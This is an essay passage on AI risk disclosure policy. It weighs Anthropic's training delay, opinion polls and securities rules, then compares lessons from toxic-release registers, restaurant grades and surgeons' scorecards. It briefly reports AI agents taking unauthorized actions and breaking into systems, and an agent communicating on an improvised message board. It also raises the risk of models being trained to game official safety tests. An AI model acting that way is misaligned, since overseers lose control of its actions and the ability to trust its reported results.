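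The six-week delay seems to have postponed dangerous capabilities by very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and estimated a median postponement of two to three days, which he thought was slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and their AI agents can keep improving their methods in December, and the run that begins in January can use the improvements.

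Lifland was more impressed by a second measure, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

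These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland also wants AI research to pause while the United States negotiates with China. But the ranking makes sense whatever one thinks of that position, because a waiting period interrupts the process by which AI speeds up AI research, and a late training run mostly does not.

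An action that hurts a company's business can be good evidence of its intentions and still do little to reduce the danger. Six weeks without a new flagship model might lose Anthropic customers, so the delay is somewhat more persuasive evidence than an essay. The company made a similar sacrifice over the summer, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The November delay was just as ad hoc, because Anthropic chose its length and could end it.

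### What the public thinks, and why

Many Americans were worried about AI by the autumn of 2026. In October the polling centre AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which reported that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought so, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's comparison of surveys includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

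These polls cannot show whether the companies' warnings caused the worry. In the same months, people heard about break-ins by AI agents, disputes over data centres and lost jobs, any of which could make them want AI to slow down. Someone who answers "too fast" may be worried about extinction or about a relative finding work. Even a rise in concern straight after Amodei's essay would be weak evidence that the essay caused it, because he was responding to events that the public had also seen.

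An experiment can separate these causes by randomly choosing who sees a warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three such experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout.

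This is good evidence against the simplest form of Whittaker's objection, that fear of the future reduces concern about the present. It does not show whether such warnings distract legislators, who have limited time for hearings and bills, or whether months of repetition affect people differently from a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether a warning makes people trust the company that issues it. To test the marketing theory directly, researchers would need to show people the same warning from a developer and from someone with nothing to sell, and ask what they thought of the developer and its products.

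### Securities rules as a way to disclose AI risk

Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly and their co-authors, who drew on about 7,800 company filings, have proposed using securities rules to make companies disclose AI risk. The idea has practical advantages. The regulator already exists, and listed companies must file regular reports. Investors who have lost money also have the motive and the legal right to look for false statements, a form of private enforcement that California's transparency law lacks.

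A general requirement to describe AI risks would probably produce more pages like the 93 in Anthropic's prospectus. Requiring companies to report particular figures, such as spending on safety research or the number of times a model entered systems without permission, would be harder to satisfy with general language and would let readers compare companies.

The main weakness is that securities law protects investors, while the worst harms from AI would fall on other people. Suppose an accident did $3 trillion of damage and bankrupted a developer worth $1 trillion. Its shareholders could lose no more than $1 trillion, so others would bear at least $2 trillion, and a developer writing a filing for shareholders has no reason to dwell on those other losses. Anthropic came close to admitting the problem when it warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI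 incident. Mowshowitz made the point more bluntly, writing that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Rules for public offerings can also miss small events. When OpenAI's staff saw an agent using an improvised message board in May, nobody had lost money, and a lawyer could reasonably have decided that investors did not need to know. But a regulator trying to prevent the next breach would have wanted that report more than almost any other. The rules also do not cover developers that stay private, however dangerous their models are.

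## Pollution registers, restaurant grades and surgeons' scorecards

Governments were making businesses and professionals publish unflattering facts about themselves long before frontier AI models existed. American factories have reported their toxic releases since the late 1980s, restaurants in Los Angeles have displayed hygiene grades since 1998, and New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. Researchers have had decades to measure the results, and some of the most encouraging early findings have not held up well.

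### Factories and toxic releases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Manufacturing plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how much of it they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the figures in a public database. The law does not limit the releases, and it lets plants estimate them instead of measuring.

The EPA published the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. It also found that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. The loss was small for a large company, but it showed that the figures contained information that was new to investors.

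Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, according to Fung and O'Rourke in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*. They considered the register far more successful than most American environmental rules and argued that it worked because the public mainly pressured the worst polluters.

Some of the fall reflected changes in reporting rather than in pollution. For Natan and Miller's *Are toxics release inventory reductions real* (1998), researchers telephoned plants about the reductions they had reported and found that some came from changes in how the plants counted their waste. The EPA later announced a small national reduction for 2004. OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* pointed out that this came mainly from new reporting rules for mining, and that without them the total would have risen slightly. Plants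 that failed to report at all seem to have distorted the figures less. When Minnesota searched for them, it found many, but most were minor polluters.

It is also hard to know how much of the real reduction disclosure caused. Nobody had recorded toxic emissions before the register existed, so researchers cannot tell whether emissions were already falling. The same plants also had to obey other pollution laws. Bui noted in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the existing evidence came mainly from share prices. A fall in share prices shows that investors disliked the news, but it doesn't show that managers cut pollution because of it.

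### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results in the window as a letter grade, with an A for a score of 90 or more. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners knew little about the results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined restaurant inspection scores with tax records and hospital admissions. Before Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Scores also rose, and the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard research group.

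Some of the improvement probably came from lenient scoring. Scores bunched at exactly 90, which suggests that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions for food poisoning to check whether kitchens were cleaner. Admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. A statistical model that also used other digestive illnesses as a comparison estimated that the grades reduced food-poisoning admissions by about 20%.

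This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that people cited the health finding in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues had accepted the finding themselves until they designed a randomised trial of grading around Seattle. They calculated that food-poisoning admissions varied so much from year to year that the trial could easily miss even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law, which far outnumber admissions.

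The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California just before the original data began. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked in about 1994 and then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading rules. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by 19.5% in Los Angeles and by 40.8% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to southern California without Los Angeles, they found the same "effect" in places where the grading rules had not changed.

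They also found a fault in the model. Jin and Leslie had intended to compare Los Angeles with other places, the period before grading with the period after, and food poisoning with other digestive illnesses. But their equation assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when food poisoning was falling and the other illnesses were rising. The table shows how much this assumption affects the estimates when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of southern California. The figures are changes in the natural logarithm of admissions, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

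| Model and illness | Los Angeles | Rest of southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, food poisoning | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Original, other digestive illness | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Corrected, food poisoning | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Corrected, other digestive illness | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect of grading is the difference for food poisoning minus the difference for other illnesses. Before rounding, this is −0.28 in the original model, a fall of about a quarter, and 0.02 in the corrected one, effectively zero. With the whole of California as the comparison, a sizeable effect remained even after the equation was corrected, until Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

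In a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that there was no significant difference from the rest of southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the whole region.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this unlikely. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline had begun four years before the grades. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread slowly. Instead, the model showed equally large falls everywhere at once. Handan-Nader and Ho's argument is the stronger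 one, and Jin and Leslie agreed that the corrected equation was more trustworthy.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so those still stand. They also did not prove that grades have no health benefit, because hospital admissions vary too much to reveal a modest one. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reported a more recent favourable result from New York, which introduced grades in 2010. Given the Los Angeles case, the obvious check on this result is whether illness also fell in nearby places without grades.

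### Heart surgeons' death rates

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so that surgeons would not look bad just for taking difficult cases. But a surgeon can notice risks in a patient that the records don't show, and can protect a good score by turning that patient away.

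Early studies of New York's scorecards found large improvements in survival after surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, objected that these studies covered only people who had the operation. If surgeons avoid the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery falls even if no surgeon has improved, and the patients they turn away may do worse.

Dranove and colleagues therefore studied all elderly Medicare patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons could not choose who was in this group. The researchers compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere, and used patients' hospital care in the previous year to measure how sick they had been.

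After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' scorecards, bypass patients there were about 4% to 5% less sick by this measure than the trend elsewhere would suggest. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. The number of bypasses rose, but only among healthier patients, who gained little from them. Among sicker patients, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about two percentage points from 9.4%, and hospital costs also rose.

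When Dranove and colleagues copied the earlier method and looked only at patients who had surgery, deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The policy could therefore look like a success or a failure in the same records, depending on whether researchers counted patients who did not have surgery. A survey the paper cites supports the less favorable result, with 63% of heart surgeons saying the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass.

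The report cards also did some good. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may suit difficult cases better. Dranove and colleagues noted that they had measured only the first few years and that the long-run benefits might be large.

Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found one such benefit in Pennsylvania, where surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance as to the prospect of profit. Knowledge at Wharton noted in an article on this research that few patients look up a doctor's results. Doctors may therefore be the most important readers of these scorecards.

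Sending surgeons their scores in private would give them less reason to avoid sick patients, but it might not improve care. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concluded from Dranove's study and a later one that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them, and that publication also leads surgeons to select patients. Kolstad studied a public report card, so his surgeons may have cared about their scores partly because their colleagues could see them too.

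### The conditions in *Full Disclosure*

*Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, compares many disclosure rules. It concludes that disclosure works when users can fit the information into decisions they already make, and when disclosers notice how users respond and have a reason to change. Restaurant grades meet both conditions. Diners see the grade at the door while deciding where to eat, and owners notice when a poor grade reduces their sales.

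More recent research supports the first condition. When San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut intentions to buy from them by a further 9% and made them less likely to receive a second alert.

According to Ho and colleagues, the book based its model of good disclosure entirely on the evidence from Los Angeles. Losing the health result does not refute the two conditions, because diners and restaurants did respond. But a rule might meet both without making anyone safer. Surgeons noticed how others might read their scores, and some responded by avoiding sick patients. It therefore also matters whether the easiest way to improve a published figure is to reduce the harm it represents.

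### How AI risk disclosure compares

| | Toxic releases | Restaurant grades | Surgeons' death rates | AI risk disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Weight of each chemical | Score and letter | Adjusted death rate | None |
| Who produces the figure | The factory | County inspectors | State agencies | Mostly the developer |
| Who can respond | Investors, neighbours, the press | Diners | Patients and doctors | Customers, specialists, officials |
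| Who is at risk | Mostly neighbours | Diners | Patients | Often people with no link to the company |

AI developers' disclosures have no equivalent of a restaurant's letter grade. Developers use different tests, give their models different amounts of time and tools, and set their own thresholds, so a customer cannot rank two models by reading their system cards. California's SB 53 does not require a common test.

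A shared measure would help even if it were crude. A kilogram of one chemical can be far more harmful than a kilogram of another, yet investors and journalists still reacted to the register. However, companies might focus on scoring well on the measure. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), Leslie warned that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on the official test without making it safer.

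The shortage of informed readers is less serious than it looks. Los Angeles needed simple letter grades because it had thousands of restaurants and millions of diners. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a small group of specialists can read every report in full. Kolstad's study of surgeons also suggests that professional peers can be an effective audience. Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach fits this pattern, because Anthropic searched its own test records without customers needing to react.

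A harder problem is that many of the people at risk are not customers. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself, but a company that stops using a dangerous model mostly protects strangers. The company may not want to stop, because a dangerous capability, unlike a dirty kitchen, can be useful to the customer. Skill at breaking into software, for example, is part of what made Claude Mythos Preview valuable to its users.

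Of the three, the pollution register is the closest match to AI disclosure, because in both cases the people at risk are seldom the company's customers. A factory's neighbours could still respond through the press, local politics and the housing market. After the register expanded in 1998, news coverage lowered the prices of homes near the largest reported polluters, but only within about half a mile. Those neighbours knew which factory was near them, whereas the future victims of an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack do not know that they will be victims, so they have no particular reason to read a risk report or organise against the company that wrote it.

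Developers also have more control over their figures than factories did. Factories estimated their own releases, but the government chose which chemicals they had to report. An AI developer usually chooses the tests as well, which gives it more ways to improve a result on paper than the plants in Natan and Miller's survey had. Outside testers would help if their methods were consistent. Ho's earlier research on New York found that restaurant inspectors differed so much that their grades were unreliable.

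Dranove and colleagues' method suggests a further safeguard, deciding in advance what to count. Developers usually publish system cards for the models they release, much as the early studies counted only the patients who had surgery. A regulator could instead list every model above a certain size, including those that never leave the company, and ask for results on each. A developer could then not improve its record by leaving out its most worrying model.

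The effects of AI disclosures are harder to measure than those of restaurant grades. Los Angeles had between 309 and 431 food-poisoning admissions a year in the original study, yet 16 years passed before anyone published a re-examination of whether grades had reduced them. The catastrophes that AI risk reports mainly concern have not happened, so researchers cannot measure whether disclosure makes them rarer. They could count lesser events, such as break-ins by AI agents, but most of those figures depend on how hard developers search their own logs. A rule that made companies search harder would raise the count at first, even if their models were becoming safer.
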